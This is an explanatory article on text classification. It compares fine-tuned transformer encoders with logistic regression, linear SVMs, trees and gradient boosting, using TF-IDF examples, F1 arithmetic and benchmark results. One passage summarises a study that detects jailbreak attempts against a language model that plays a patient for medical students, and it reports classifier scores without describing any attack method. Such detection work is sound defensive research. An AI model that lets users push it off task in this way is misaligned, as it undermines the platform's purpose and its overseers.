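# Comparing transformer text classifiers with logistic regression, decision trees and gradient boosting

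## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

Text classification assigns texts to categories fixed in advance. Mail programs separate spam from ordinary messages, newspapers file articles under sections, and companies sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Since the 1990s the usual approach has been supervised learning, in which people label a collection of texts by hand and an algorithm uses those examples to derive a rule for labelling new texts.

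The most prominent text classifier since 2018 has been the transformer, a large neural network trained on billions of words of ordinary text before it sees any labelled examples. Logistic regression, decision trees and gradient boosting (a sum of many small trees) are older, far smaller and take far less computation to train. Papers that present a transformer for a classification task usually compare it with one or more of these older models, called baselines. They usually report that the transformer has a higher F1 score, a single number that combines two kinds of error. How much this result matters depends on how each model works and what F1 measures.

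### Texts, labels and three sets

Four invented film reviews are enough to show the mechanics:

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | great film, great cast | positive |
| 2 | great story, warm music | positive |
| 3 | dull film, weak cast | negative |
| 4 | not great, dull film | negative |

A task is binary when there are two categories and each text belongs to exactly one of them. Adding a third category, such as "mixed", makes it multi-class. In a multi-label task, a text can have any number of labels, including none, so one review could be labelled both "acting" and "music". Sebastiani points out in *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* that a multi-label task can be split into separate yes-or-no questions, one per category, if the categories are independent of each other.

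The labels are human judgments, and people disagree about them. Sebastiani's example is a news article about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie, which an expert could reasonably file under politics, jazz, both or neither. A classifier's score therefore measures how well it agrees with whoever labelled the texts.

Researchers divide their labelled texts into three parts. The model learns from the training set, here the four reviews. Researchers compare different settings of the model on the validation set, sometimes called the development set, and keep the best. They use the test set only at the end, to get the score they report in the paper. Sebastiani warns that if test texts play any part in building the classifier, including the choice of settings, the results will probably look unrealistically good. Where labelled texts are scarce, researchers often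 use cross-validation instead. They cut the collection into, say, ten parts, train ten times with a different part held out each time, and average the ten scores.

### Turning words into numbers

Logistic regression and trees need a fixed-length list of numbers, so each review must be converted into one. The standard method is to give every word in the training set its own column. The four reviews contain nine different words, so each review becomes nine numbers. Real collections need many more columns. According to *Feature extraction*, a guide page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, 10,000 short texts such as emails contain roughly 100,000 different words, but each text uses only 100 to 1,000 of them, so nearly all the entries are zero.

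The number in each column could simply be the word's count, but then "the" and "is" would swamp everything else. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) weights the count down for words that occur in many texts. Sebastiani gives the standard form:

tfidf(t, d) = (count of word t in text d) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of training texts and n is the number of them that contain t. "Great" occurs twice in review 1 and appears in three of the four reviews, so its weight in review 1 is 2 × ln(4/3) = 0.58. "Cast" occurs once in review 1 but has a higher weight there, ln(4/2) = 0.69, because it appears in only two of the four reviews. A word found in all four reviews would have a weight of ln(1) = 0 and so have no effect.

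The formula has many variants, so two papers can both report a "TF-IDF baseline" and have fed their models different numbers. By default, scikit-learn uses log((1 + N)/(1 + n)) + 1 for the second factor and then rescales each text so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. With this version, review 1 gets 0.78 for "great", 0.48 for "cast" and 0.39 for "film", and "great" now has the largest weight.

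All the variants discard word order, so "not great, dull film" and "not dull, great film" get identical vectors, even though the first is negative and the second is positive. Adding columns for pairs of neighbouring words, such as "not great", recovers some of the word order but makes the table much larger. Words that never occurred in the training set are harder to handle. They have no columns, so a new review consisting only of an unseen word such as "tedious" becomes a row of zeros.

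### Logistic regression and the linear SVM

Logistic regression gives each column a weight, multiplies each number in the text's row by its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b. The logistic function then squeezes the sum z into a probability between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b  and  P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose "great" has weight 2, "dull" −2, "not" −1, and everything else, including b, is 0. With scikit-learn's version of TF-IDF, review 1 gets z = 2 × 0.78 ≈ 1.57 and a probability of 0.83. Review 4 gets z = −0.83 and a probability of 0.30. The model labels a review "positive" if its probability is above a decision threshold, normally 0.5, so it classifies both correctly. The inputs don't have to be values for individual words. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through a longer film review using six hand-made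 features, including the number of words from a list of positive terms and the presence of an exclamation mark, and gets a probability of 0.70. The label "logistic regression" in a results table therefore doesn't fully describe a baseline, because it doesn't specify the inputs.

Training means finding good weights. For each training text the model incurs a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct label, and the algorithm looks for weights that make the total small. Left at that, the four reviews would cause trouble: nine weights can separate four texts perfectly, and the loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow without limit. Hence a penalty on large weights. Apart from a constant factor, the default objective in scikit-learn's *Linear Models* is

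sum of losses + (1/C) × ½(w₁² + w₂² + …)

A small C means a strong penalty. The default in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* is C = 1, which can make a large difference to the weights. At that setting, the penalty alone for the weights above is ½(4 + 4 + 1) = 4.5, whereas a model with every weight at zero, which gives each review a probability of 0.5, has a total loss of only 4 × ln 2 = 2.77. Training would therefore produce much smaller weights. At C = 100, the penalty of 4.5 falls to 0.045 and hardly restrains the weights.

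A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same weighted sum, z, as logistic regression but uses a different loss, max(0, 1 − yz), where y is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. Review 1, with z = 1.57, is far enough on the correct side of the boundary to have a loss of 0, while review 4 has a loss of 0.17. Only texts that are misclassified or close to the boundary influence training, and the output is a score rather than a probability. The two models are similar when used to assign labels, and many studies use them interchangeably. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, recommend either one on single-word TF-IDF features as a first baseline. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) reviewed comparison studies in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a survey since extended to methods published up to May 2026. Those studies found these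 two the strongest of the classical models. Either can be called a "linear baseline".

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree classifies a text through a series of tests, each on a single column. To build one, the algorithm tries every column and every cut-off, keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups purest, and repeats the search inside each group. Testing for the word "dull" is enough to separate the four reviews, because it appears in both negative reviews (3 and 4) and in neither positive one (1 and 2). The tree classifies its training set perfectly, but it would label "weak story" positive because it tests only for "dull".

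A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees and combines their predictions by vote. To make the trees differ, the algorithm trains each on a random resample of the texts and considers only a few randomly chosen columns at each question. When "dull" is not among them, the tree might use "warm" or "weak" instead. The forest therefore draws on more of the vocabulary than any single tree, and the mistakes of individual trees partly cancel.

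Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the implementation that most papers use. Each leaf holds a score. A text lands in one leaf per tree, and the logistic function turns the sum of those leaves' scores into a probability. In our example, all four reviews start at a probability of 0.5, so each is off by 0.5. The first tree splits on "dull". A leaf's score is the sum of its texts' errors (label minus probability p, where the label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative) divided by the sum of their p(1 − p) values plus a penalty term λ. With λ = 1, the leaf for reviews without "dull" gets (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.25 + 0.25 + 1) = 0.67, and the other leaf gets −0.67. The algorithm then multiplies the scores by, say, 0.3 to leave room for later trees. The scores become 0.2 and −0.2, and the probabilities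 move to 0.55 and 0.45. The second tree is fitted to the remaining errors of 0.45, and the process continues for perhaps several hundred rounds.

XGBoost appears in so many results tables partly because of its record in competitions. The contest site Kaggle published 29 winning solutions on its blog in 2015, and 17 of them used XGBoost. Chen and Guestrin list web text classification among the problems, but most of the others, such as sales forecasting and particle physics, have little to do with text. Trees are less suited to word counts than one might expect from that record.

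### Transformer encoders

A transformer encoder takes the text itself as input, with its words in order. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model on which RoBERTa and many others are based. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, which encodes the token's identity and position. Twelve layers then recompute every vector, each time mixing in information from all the other tokens on both sides. By the last layer, the vector for "great" in review 4 contains some information from the "not" before it, so it differs from the vector for "great" in review 1, whereas a TF-IDF table puts both occurrences in the same column.

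The network has 110 million adjustable numbers, and four reviews, or even four thousand, are hardly enough to set them all. Most of the adjustment happens in pretraining, which requires no labels. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a blank, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Learning that "tedious" appears where "dull" does, and that "not" changes the meaning of what follows, helps the network do this.

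Fine-tuning then adapts the network to the task. Researchers add a small classification layer on top of the vector for the special token and continue training on the labelled texts, adjusting all the weights, old and new. For two labels, the layer adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Devlin and colleagues passed over the training data three times for each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They reported that any result in their paper takes a few hours to produce on one graphics processor, or less on more specialised hardware.

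An encoder also has a maximum input length. By default, BERT processes only the first 512 tokens of a text, while TF-IDF counts every word regardless of length. Newer encoders accept longer inputs; ModernBERT's limit is 8,192 tokens. The limit seldom matters for film reviews, but it does for long texts such as court judgments.

The large language models behind chatbots are also transformers, mostly of a kind called decoders. They learn by predicting the next token, and each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. In review 4, the vector for "great" could reflect "not", which comes before it, but not "dull", which comes after. A user can prompt such a model to classify a review by describing the task, perhaps with a few labelled examples, and the model gives the label in its answer. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on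 labelled texts, but this takes more computing power than fine-tuning an encoder because the model is much bigger. Scherp and colleagues conclude that prompted models generally do not outperform fine-tuned encoders when training data is plentiful. However, the language models they compare include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, so the conclusion may not hold for the models of late 2026. In papers that compare "a transformer" with logistic regression, the transformer is usually a fine-tuned encoder.

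### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose logistic regression, trained on a realistic number of reviews, now labels a test set of 100 new ones, of which 40 are positive:

| | Actually positive | Actually negative |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "positive" | 30 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) |
| Model answers "negative" | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 40 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, TP/(TP + FP) = 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the truly positive reviews that the model finds, TP/(TP + FN) = 30/40 = 0.75. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A model that always predicts "positive" has a recall of 1, and one that predicts "positive" only when its estimated probability is very high will usually have high precision but miss most of the positive reviews.

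F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which sits closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does. Substituting the definitions gives a form that is easier to read:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 60 / (60 + 20 + 10) = 0.67

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, largely because they can make a useless classifier look good. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" has an accuracy (the share of all answers that are correct) of 99.99%, but its recall is zero. An F1 of 0.67 is also hard to interpret on its own. In the film example, answering "positive" to all 100 reviews gives an F1 of 80/(80 + 60) = 0.57. F1 also changes with the decision threshold, and with more than two classes it has several averaged versions that can differ widely.

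### The usual claim

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT labels the same 100 reviews and finds 32 of the 40 positive ones, with 16 false positives. Its F1 is 64/(64 + 16 + 8) = 0.73. The paper's abstract would then report that the new model beats logistic regression by 6 points of F1, where a point is 0.01, and would often give the gap between the new model and XGBoost in the same sentence.

In this example, the 6 points come from six reviews, with two more positives found and four fewer false alarms. A different hundred reviews might have given a different result. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about a lead of 0.04, which can't by itself establish that the leading model is better, because the lead may be due to the particular test set.

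Chance is only part of the difficulty, because "BERT" and "logistic regression" can each refer to models trained in different ways. Scherp and colleagues collected published results for the same BERT model on the same datasets and train-test splits, and found that accuracy differed by up to 13 points between papers. They suspect learning rates, preprocessing, random seeds and unequal tuning effort, among other causes. A 6-point gap between two models is less impressive when published scores for one of them can vary by twice as much.

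Lin and colleagues traced a difference in BERT's scores on one dataset to the way long documents were handled. In 2022, Chalkidis and colleagues had scored several models on LexGLUE, a set of legal benchmark datasets (labelled collections on which researchers compare models). On the dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they reported an F1, pooled over all labels, of 64.5 out of 100 for a linear SVM and 71.2 for BERT. Lin and colleagues ran BERT in the ordinary way, with a search over its settings, and got 61.9. The documents were long, and an ordinary run drops everything after the first 512 tokens. Chalkidis and colleagues had instead cut each document into as many as 64 segments, run BERT on each, and combined the results with a second transformer. When Lin and colleagues copied that procedure, they reproduced the higher score. BERT scored 6.7 points above the linear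 SVM with the segmented documents and 2.6 points below it with the ordinary method.

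## Why do linear models usually beat trees and boosting on word counts?

The linear SVM in the legal comparison used only word counts. On TF-IDF features, gradient boosting usually scores below logistic regression and linear SVMs, even though it can represent combinations of words, which a weighted sum cannot. This is probably because the evidence for a text's label is spread across many words, most of them rare, and each shifts the odds only a little.

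### Adding up small pieces of evidence

Suppose half of 1,000 film reviews are negative, and the word "plodding" occurs in 10 reviews, 9 of them negative. The odds that a review with this word is negative are then 9 to 1. A weight in logistic regression is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so if the columns record only whether a word is present, "plodding" should get a weight of about ln 9 = 2.2 towards "negative", before the penalty shrinks it. If "contrived" has the same record and the two words occur independently within each class, a review containing both has odds of 81 to 1, and adding the two weights gives the logarithm of these odds. Even weak words can add up to strong evidence under the same assumption, since twenty words that each favour "negative" by only 1.3 to 1 give combined odds of about 190 to 1.

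Every word in the review contributes to that sum. A decision tree of depth d tests at most d words before it assigns a label, so a tree of depth 6 can use at most six of twenty weak clues. To reproduce the full sum for twenty words, a tree would generally need a leaf for every combination of present and absent words. That is 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, and there are only 1,000 reviews to fill them.

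Most of the tests also have the same outcome for almost every review. If a tree tests six words that each occur in 1% of reviews, independently of each other, about 94% of the reviews contain none of the six, so they all reach the same leaf and get the same label.

### What one split gains

The usual measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is 2p(1 − p) for two classes, where p is the share of negative reviews. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an evenly mixed one, so the 1,000 reviews start at 0.5. Splitting on "plodding" produces a group of 10 with an impurity of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a group of 990, of which 491 are negative, with an impurity of 0.49997. Weighted by size, the result is

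0.01 × 0.18 + 0.99 × 0.49997 = 0.497

The word points the right way nine times out of ten, and yet the split lowers impurity only from 0.500 to 0.497. Some algebra shows why:

gain = 2 × s(1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀)²

Here s is the share of reviews that contain the word, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of negative reviews with and without it. When s is 0.01, the gain is tiny however well the word predicts the label. If a vague but common word such as "plot" occurs in 300 reviews, 180 of them negative, its gain is 0.0086, more than twice that of "plodding" (0.0032), so the algorithm splits on "plot" first.

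The tree then searches for its next split separately in the 300 reviews with "plot" and the 700 without it. If the ten reviews containing "plodding" are spread evenly, three are in the first group and seven in the second, and each further split can divide them again. Sebastiani notes that a fully grown tree may have branches too specific to its training texts, which is why most methods prune the tree afterwards. A branch based on three reviews is an obvious candidate for pruning. Logistic regression instead uses all ten reviews to estimate its weight for "plodding".

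### How boosting recovers the sum

Gradient boosting adds the scores of many trees, so it isn't limited to d words. If every tree has a depth of one, each tests a single word, and their total is a weighted sum over words, much like the one in logistic regression. Boosting can therefore represent additive evidence, but it builds the sum slowly.

The leaf formula from the film-review example shows how slowly boosting builds up the score for one word. With "negative" coded as 1, the ten reviews containing "plodding" have errors that add up to 9 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4. With λ = 1, their leaf gets a score of 4/(2.5 + 1) = 1.14, which the multiplier of 0.3 reduces to 0.34. If no other split affects these reviews, three trees that test "plodding" bring the total to 0.85 and ten trees bring it to 1.74, still short of 2.2. Boosting has to repeat this process for thousands of other words, whereas logistic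 regression adjusts all its word weights together.

Deeper trees speed this up, mainly by testing more words rather than by finding combinations of them. Two unrelated words that each occur in 1% of texts would appear together in about one text in 10,000, so a collection of 1,000 reviews probably has no example of the pair. The tree instead grows along the branch where the words are absent, testing one rare word after another. A tree of depth 6 can test six words this way, but a review that contains two of them leaves that branch at the first, so the tree usually doesn't count the second and later trees have to account for it.

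Adding trees brings in more of the vocabulary but takes more computing time, and a smaller multiplier requires more trees. Column sampling, which gives each tree a random part of the vocabulary, stops the same few common words from dominating every tree. But if each tree gets 10% of the columns, it can use only about ten words of a review with 100 different words, and two or three of a 25-word sentence.

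XGBoost also has a setting called gamma, the smallest reduction in loss that justifies a split. By the formula in Chen and Guestrin's paper, the first split on "plodding" reduces the loss by about 2.3. *Evaluating Text Classification* (Reusens, Stevens and colleagues) tuned XGBoost on 20 datasets, searching gamma values from 1 to 10. The upper half of that range would exclude "plodding" altogether. The search also covered depths from 3 to 7, between 10 and 10,000 trees, and column samples from 10% to 100%. Each search tried at most 30 combinations and varied these settings together, so the results don't show how much any one setting matters.

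### Scores on TF-IDF features

Scherp and colleagues ran XGBoost and a linear SVM on TF-IDF features of five benchmark datasets. They took the scores for logistic regression from a paper by Ragesh and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Texts | Linear SVM | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20ng | newsgroup posts, 20 classes | 83.4 | 73.3 | 83.7 |
| R8 | Reuters news, 8 classes | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
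| R52 | Reuters news, 52 classes | 94.7 | 88.8 | 90.7 |
| ohsumed | medical abstracts, 23 classes | 67.4 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| MR | single sentences from film reviews, 2 classes | 76.4 | 64.5 | 76.3 |

The SVM beats XGBoost on all five datasets, by 2.7 points on R8 and 11.9 on MR. The SVM used single words and default settings, with C = 1. The survey lists no hyperparameters for XGBoost, so a reader can't tell whether anyone tuned it. Default settings may also suit the SVM better than XGBoost. Sebastiani cites Joachims, who introduced SVMs to text classification, as arguing that they need no tuning on a validation set because a theoretically justified default also works best.

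Tuning probably explains part of the 12-point gap on MR. Reusens and colleagues used the same collection of 10,662 film-review sentences, and their tuned XGBoost had an F1 of 0.70, against 0.73 for a linear SVM and 0.74 for logistic regression. They prepared the texts differently and report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of the classes, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Still, their gap of 3 or 4 points is much smaller.

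Logistic regression scores 1.4 points below XGBoost on R8, but this is weak evidence for boosting. The two linear models score nearly the same on 20ng and MR, but differ by 4 to 6 points on the other three datasets. The gap is rarely that large when the same researchers run both. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) tested both on 22 datasets and found scores within one point of each other on 19. Differences in how the two teams prepared the texts, or too strong a penalty in the logistic regression, could easily explain the result on R8.

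Reusens and colleagues tuned XGBoost and logistic regression and averaged ten runs. On TF-IDF features, logistic regression has the higher F1 on 16 of the 20 datasets and ties on three. The exception is WOS, which contains scientific publications in seven classes, where XGBoost scores 0.91 and logistic regression 0.89. Broad research fields may have enough common technical terms for a few tests to identify them, but the lead is no larger than the standard deviation of XGBoost's runs (0.02). XGBoost's runs varied far more on some other datasets, with standard deviations of 0.10 on AGNews (news articles) and 0.13 on CARER (tweets labelled by emotion), compared with 0.01 or less for logistic regression. A few bad runs may therefore account for some of XGBoost's deficit on those two datasets.

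Random forests have the same difficulty with rare words. Cunha and colleagues tuned their forests by trying 50, 100 and 200 trees and varying the share of columns available at each split. The forest still scored below the linear SVM on all 22 datasets, with gaps ranging from 0.2 points of macro-F1 on one set of scientific abstracts to 18.5 on a set of tweets. It was also often slower. On DBLP, a collection of 38,128 texts, training and testing took 1,017 seconds for the forest and 119 for the SVM.

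Random forests can also beat linear models. On a dataset of sarcastic and ordinary news headlines, Reusens and colleagues report an F1 of 0.96 for a random forest on TF-IDF features, 0.91 for logistic regression and 0.90 for RoBERTa. They cite two releases of the headline collection. If their dataset combines the two, some test headlines may also be in the training set, which would favour a forest because deep trees can memorise the texts they train on.

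### Trees in the early years of text classification

Sebastiani's survey lists studies from 1991 and 1994 that used decision trees as the main classifier. By the end of the decade, trees appeared more often as baselines or as members of a committee, a group of classifiers whose answers are combined.

The evidence on single trees was mixed. Two studies from 1998 compared them with SVMs on the ten largest categories of a Reuters news collection, and both reported the breakeven point, where precision equals recall. Joachims found 0.794 for a tree and 0.864 for an SVM. Dumais and colleagues found 0.884 for a tree and 0.920 for an SVM. Sebastiani thought the Dumais result would revive interest in trees, but he considered the data as a whole "hardly sufficient to say anything about decision trees".

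Combined trees had a better record. On a version of the Reuters collection with 90 categories, Weiss and colleagues reported a breakeven point of 0.878 for a committee of trees with an average of 16 leaves each. Sebastiani lists three SVM results for that version, 0.841, 0.859 and 0.870. He ranked boosting in the top group alongside SVMs, but warned that comparisons between different authors' experiments are unreliable. The three SVM scores differ by up to 0.029, which is more than the committee's 0.008 lead over the best of them.

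These successes are consistent with the mechanism. BoosTexter, the best-known boosting system of the time, used trees with a single test each, so its output was a weighted sum over words. The Reuters topics may also have suited trees, because an article about wheat prices will nearly always contain the word "wheat". The number of examples also mattered. Sebastiani reports that Joachims compared SVMs, trees and three other methods and found them similarly effective on categories with at least 300 positive training texts. With that many examples, a tree can split several times before its groups become too small.

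Even then, the additional computation didn't always give better results. Schapire and colleagues found in 1998 that an improved version of Rocchio's method, a simple linear classifier built from average word weights, was about as effective as boosting and 60 times faster to train.

### Where trees are the right baseline

Trees do better when there are few columns and every text has an informative value in each. Suppose a feature divides the 1,000 reviews into two groups of 500, one 60% negative and the other 40%. The feature is much weaker evidence of a review's label than the word "plodding", but its Gini gain is 0.02, about six times that of "plodding". The split also leaves 500 reviews in each group for the next test.

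Reusens and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Besides TF-IDF, they used FastText, which builds a dense vector for each text from pretrained word vectors. They ranked eleven combinations of model and input by F1 on each dataset, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks:

| Input | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 4.20 | 7.95 |
| FastText | 6.40 | 7.15 |

With dense vectors, the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost shrinks from 3.75 places to 0.75, mostly because logistic regression does worse. XGBoost improves by less than one place, and trees are still not the better choice.

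Trees and boosting have an advantage when the meaning of one feature depends on another. In product reviews, "light" may be praise for a laptop but a complaint about a torch. Logistic regression has only one weight for "light", unless someone adds a separate column for each combination of word and product type. A tree can test the product type first and then the word. Metadata such as price, message length, sender or time of posting often works like this. Its effect may also reverse, as when very short and very long messages are both suspicious. If a paper's baseline can use such columns, boosting belongs in the comparison.

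Whether there are any such interactions to find is another matter. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied a platform on which medical students interview a patient played by a language model. Some students try to push the conversation off task or into unprofessional territory, which the study calls a jailbreak. Six people rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. The researchers fine-tuned encoders from the BERT family to predict these four ratings from the text. They then trained seven classifiers, with default settings, on nothing but the four predicted numbers. As a check, they also trained the classifiers on the human ratings. The test set had 281 messages from 11 separate conversations. Four of the classifiers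 had these F1 scores:

| Classifier | F1 from predicted ratings | F1 from human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.642 | 0.857 |
| XGBoost | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| Logistic regression | 0.770 | 0.855 |
| Random forest | 0.781 | 0.846 |

Boosting is no longer far behind logistic regression. The precision and recall for the predicted ratings imply that the test set had 61 jailbreaks, of which logistic regression found 52 and XGBoost 51, each with 22 false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks and ordinary messages are close to linearly separable on these features, meaning that a weighted sum of the four numbers can nearly tell them apart. If so, boosting can add little. Trees are a sensible baseline for four dense columns, but they won't necessarily beat a linear model.

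### What a single tree is good for

The main advantage of a single tree is that people can read it. A small tree might be equivalent to the rule "if medical relevance is below 2 and professionalism is below 2, flag the message", which a teacher could check, dispute or apply by hand. Sebastiani gives this readability as the advantage of trees over numeric classifiers. Fitting a shallow tree is also a quick way to find out whether one or two words are nearly enough to predict the label.

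A single decision tree is a poor baseline because its score depends heavily on how clean the features are. In the clinical study, the tree did slightly better than logistic regression on the human ratings but far worse on the predicted ones. Nguyen and colleagues suspect overfitting. Hard cut-offs probably contribute, since a small error in a predicted rating can send a message down the wrong branch. A fuzzy decision tree, which uses gradual cut-offs, reached 0.769 on the same predicted ratings.

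With those ratings as input, the single tree scores 13 points below logistic regression. A paper that compared its transformer only with the tree would report a lead 13 points larger than if it had compared the same transformer with logistic regression.

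## How large is the transformers' lead, and where does it vanish?

A fine-tuned encoder usually beats a linear baseline by a few points when the categories are topics and by about ten when they are opinions. On some datasets it has no lead. Most of the evidence comes from three broad comparisons, one of which seems to contradict the other two.

### Topics and opinions

Cunha and colleagues trained 12 methods on 22 datasets. Three were classical models on TF-IDF features (a linear SVM, logistic regression and a random forest), four were transformers of roughly BERT's size, and five were much larger open language models such as Llama 3.1, which the researchers also fine-tuned. They scored every method by macro-F1 in ten-fold cross-validation, or five-fold for the three largest datasets. For nine of the datasets, RoBERTa compares with the best classical model as follows:

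| Dataset | Texts | Best classical | RoBERTa | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | questions, by type of answer | 68.8 | 95.5 | 26.7 |
| SST1 | film-review sentences, 5 grades | 34.8 | 53.8 | 19.0 |
| Twitter | tweets, 6 classes | 64.0 | 78.4 | 14.4 |
| Movie Review | film-review sentences, 2 classes | 75.9 | 89.0 | 13.1 |
| OHSUMED | medical abstracts | 72.9 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| yelp_reviews | whole customer reviews | 94.9 | 97.9 | 3.0 |
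| DBLP | computer science papers | 79.7 | 81.4 | 1.7 |
| WOS-5736 | scientific abstracts | 91.7 | 90.5 | −1.2 |
| 20NG | newsgroup posts | 89.8 | 86.8 | −3.0 |

RoBERTa's median lead is 2.6 points on the 11 topic datasets and 12.2 points on the eight sentiment datasets. On the three largest collections, which the researchers list separately, it leads by 1.4 to 5.3 points. The evidence for the sentiment figure is narrow because five of the eight datasets consist of sentences from film reviews. Two of those have exactly 10,662 texts each, so they may be one collection prepared in two ways.

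The size of the lead also depends on the transformer. BERT scores below the best classical model on four of the 11 topic datasets, and on Twitter it leads by only half a point, while RoBERTa leads by 14.

Scherp and colleagues report a similar pattern on the five datasets where XGBoost trailed the SVM. BERT is more accurate than the better of two linear SVMs by 0.5 points on R8, 1.5 on R52, 2.2 on ohsumed, 3.8 on 20ng and 9.3 on MR, the only sentiment dataset of the five. BERT had a tuned learning rate and the SVMs ran at default settings, so these gaps may be slightly too wide. The survey also lists a linear SVM that adjusts its word weights by matching the texts against the class names. BERT leads that model by only 1.7 points on 20ng, 1.0 on R52 and 0.1 on R8.

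### A tie that includes failed runs

Reusens and colleagues, by contrast, found no average lead for RoBERTa over logistic regression on TF-IDF features in 42,800 training runs. Both have an F1 of 0.71 averaged over 20 datasets, four each for fake news, topics, emotions, positive or negative opinion, and sarcasm. Logistic regression ranked first on fake news and topics. The best-ranked model overall was a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions, but it was not significantly better than RoBERTa or logistic regression.

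RoBERTa's average includes datasets on which its training failed. One is Silicone, which contains 102,979 lines of dialogue in seven emotion classes. All ten RoBERTa models gave the same label to more than 90% of the texts. Their accuracy was still respectable because one class dominates the dataset, but their macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.19, against 0.30 for logistic regression. A model that always gives one label can't score above 1/7, or 0.14, because its F1 is zero on the other six classes.

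On two of the sarcasm datasets, RoBERTa labelled almost every text as not sarcastic. On a set of customer reviews it scored 0.56, against 0.74 for logistic regression. Without these four datasets, RoBERTa averages 0.78 and logistic regression 0.75. Leaving them out favours RoBERTa, because it did badly on all four. But anyone checking the validation results would probably have noticed a model giving nearly every text the same label and retrained it. The average of 0.71 includes the risk of failed training, and 0.78 is closer to what RoBERTa achieves when training works.

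Older networks can fail in the same way. In *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Review Dataset*, Thakar, Abu Sheha and Thompson (2026) trained ten models on 21,000 reviews in three balanced classes. Three of their recurrent networks had F1 scores of 0.17 to 0.19, close to what a model gets by always giving one label. The BiLSTM, also a recurrent network, reached 0.73, below the linear SVM's 0.76.

### Why the averages disagree

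A transformer's average lead depends on how many of the datasets are about sentiment. RoBERTa leads by an average of 7.4 points across all 22 datasets in the first comparison, while BERT leads by an average of 3.4 points in the survey, where four of the five datasets are about topics. But the mix of tasks doesn't explain why Reusens and colleagues found a tie, because 12 of their 20 datasets involve emotion, opinion or sarcasm. Those 12 include all four datasets on which RoBERTa did so badly, so it failed on the kinds of tasks where it would normally have its largest lead.

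Rankings also don't show the size of a lead. If RoBERTa won by 13 points on one dataset and lost by one point on another, it would be 6 points ahead on average but tied in a ranking. In this comparison, RoBERTa beat logistic regression on nine datasets, tied on one and lost on ten. Four of the losses were by only one or two points, but each counts as much in a head-to-head ranking as RoBERTa's 14-point win on a set of emotional tweets.

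Several datasets appear in more than one of the three comparisons. The table gives RoBERTa's lead, in points, over the best ordinary linear baseline:

| Dataset | Cunha and colleagues | Reusens and colleagues | Scherp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 13.1 | 13 | 11.3 |
| Medical abstracts (ohsumed) | 4.9 | not tested | 5.8 |
| AG News | 2.4 | −2 | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | −3.0 | −7 | 3.1 |

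The measures and text selections differ slightly, but the lead on film-review sentences is almost the same in all three. On AG News, the linear baselines scored 0.92 and 0.91, while RoBERTa scored 0.94 in one study and 0.89 in the other, so the disagreement comes from how the two teams trained the transformer.

On 20 Newsgroups, studies disagree about whether transformers lead at all. The posts average about 550 words, but Cunha and colleagues let RoBERTa process at most 256 tokens of each, while their SVM counted every word. They also used cross-validation, whereas the survey used the standard split by date. A random split can put posts from the same discussion in both the training and test sets. This probably helps a model that counts words, because names and signatures recur within a discussion.

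### Word order and negation

TF-IDF gives "not good, just long" and "good, just not long" the same vector, although the first is a complaint and the second is mild praise. Suppose a logistic regression uses only the presence or absence of each word, with weights of 2 for "good", −1 for "not", −0.5 for "long" and 0 for "just". Both texts get z = 0.5, which gives a 0.62 probability of being positive. The two sums would be equal with any other weights too.

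Columns for pairs of neighbouring words separate the two texts, since only the first contains "not good". If that pair has a weight of −2, z falls to −1.5 for the first text and the probability falls to 0.18. But the model can learn this weight only if "not good" is common enough in the training set. The pair also doesn't occur in "not a very good film".

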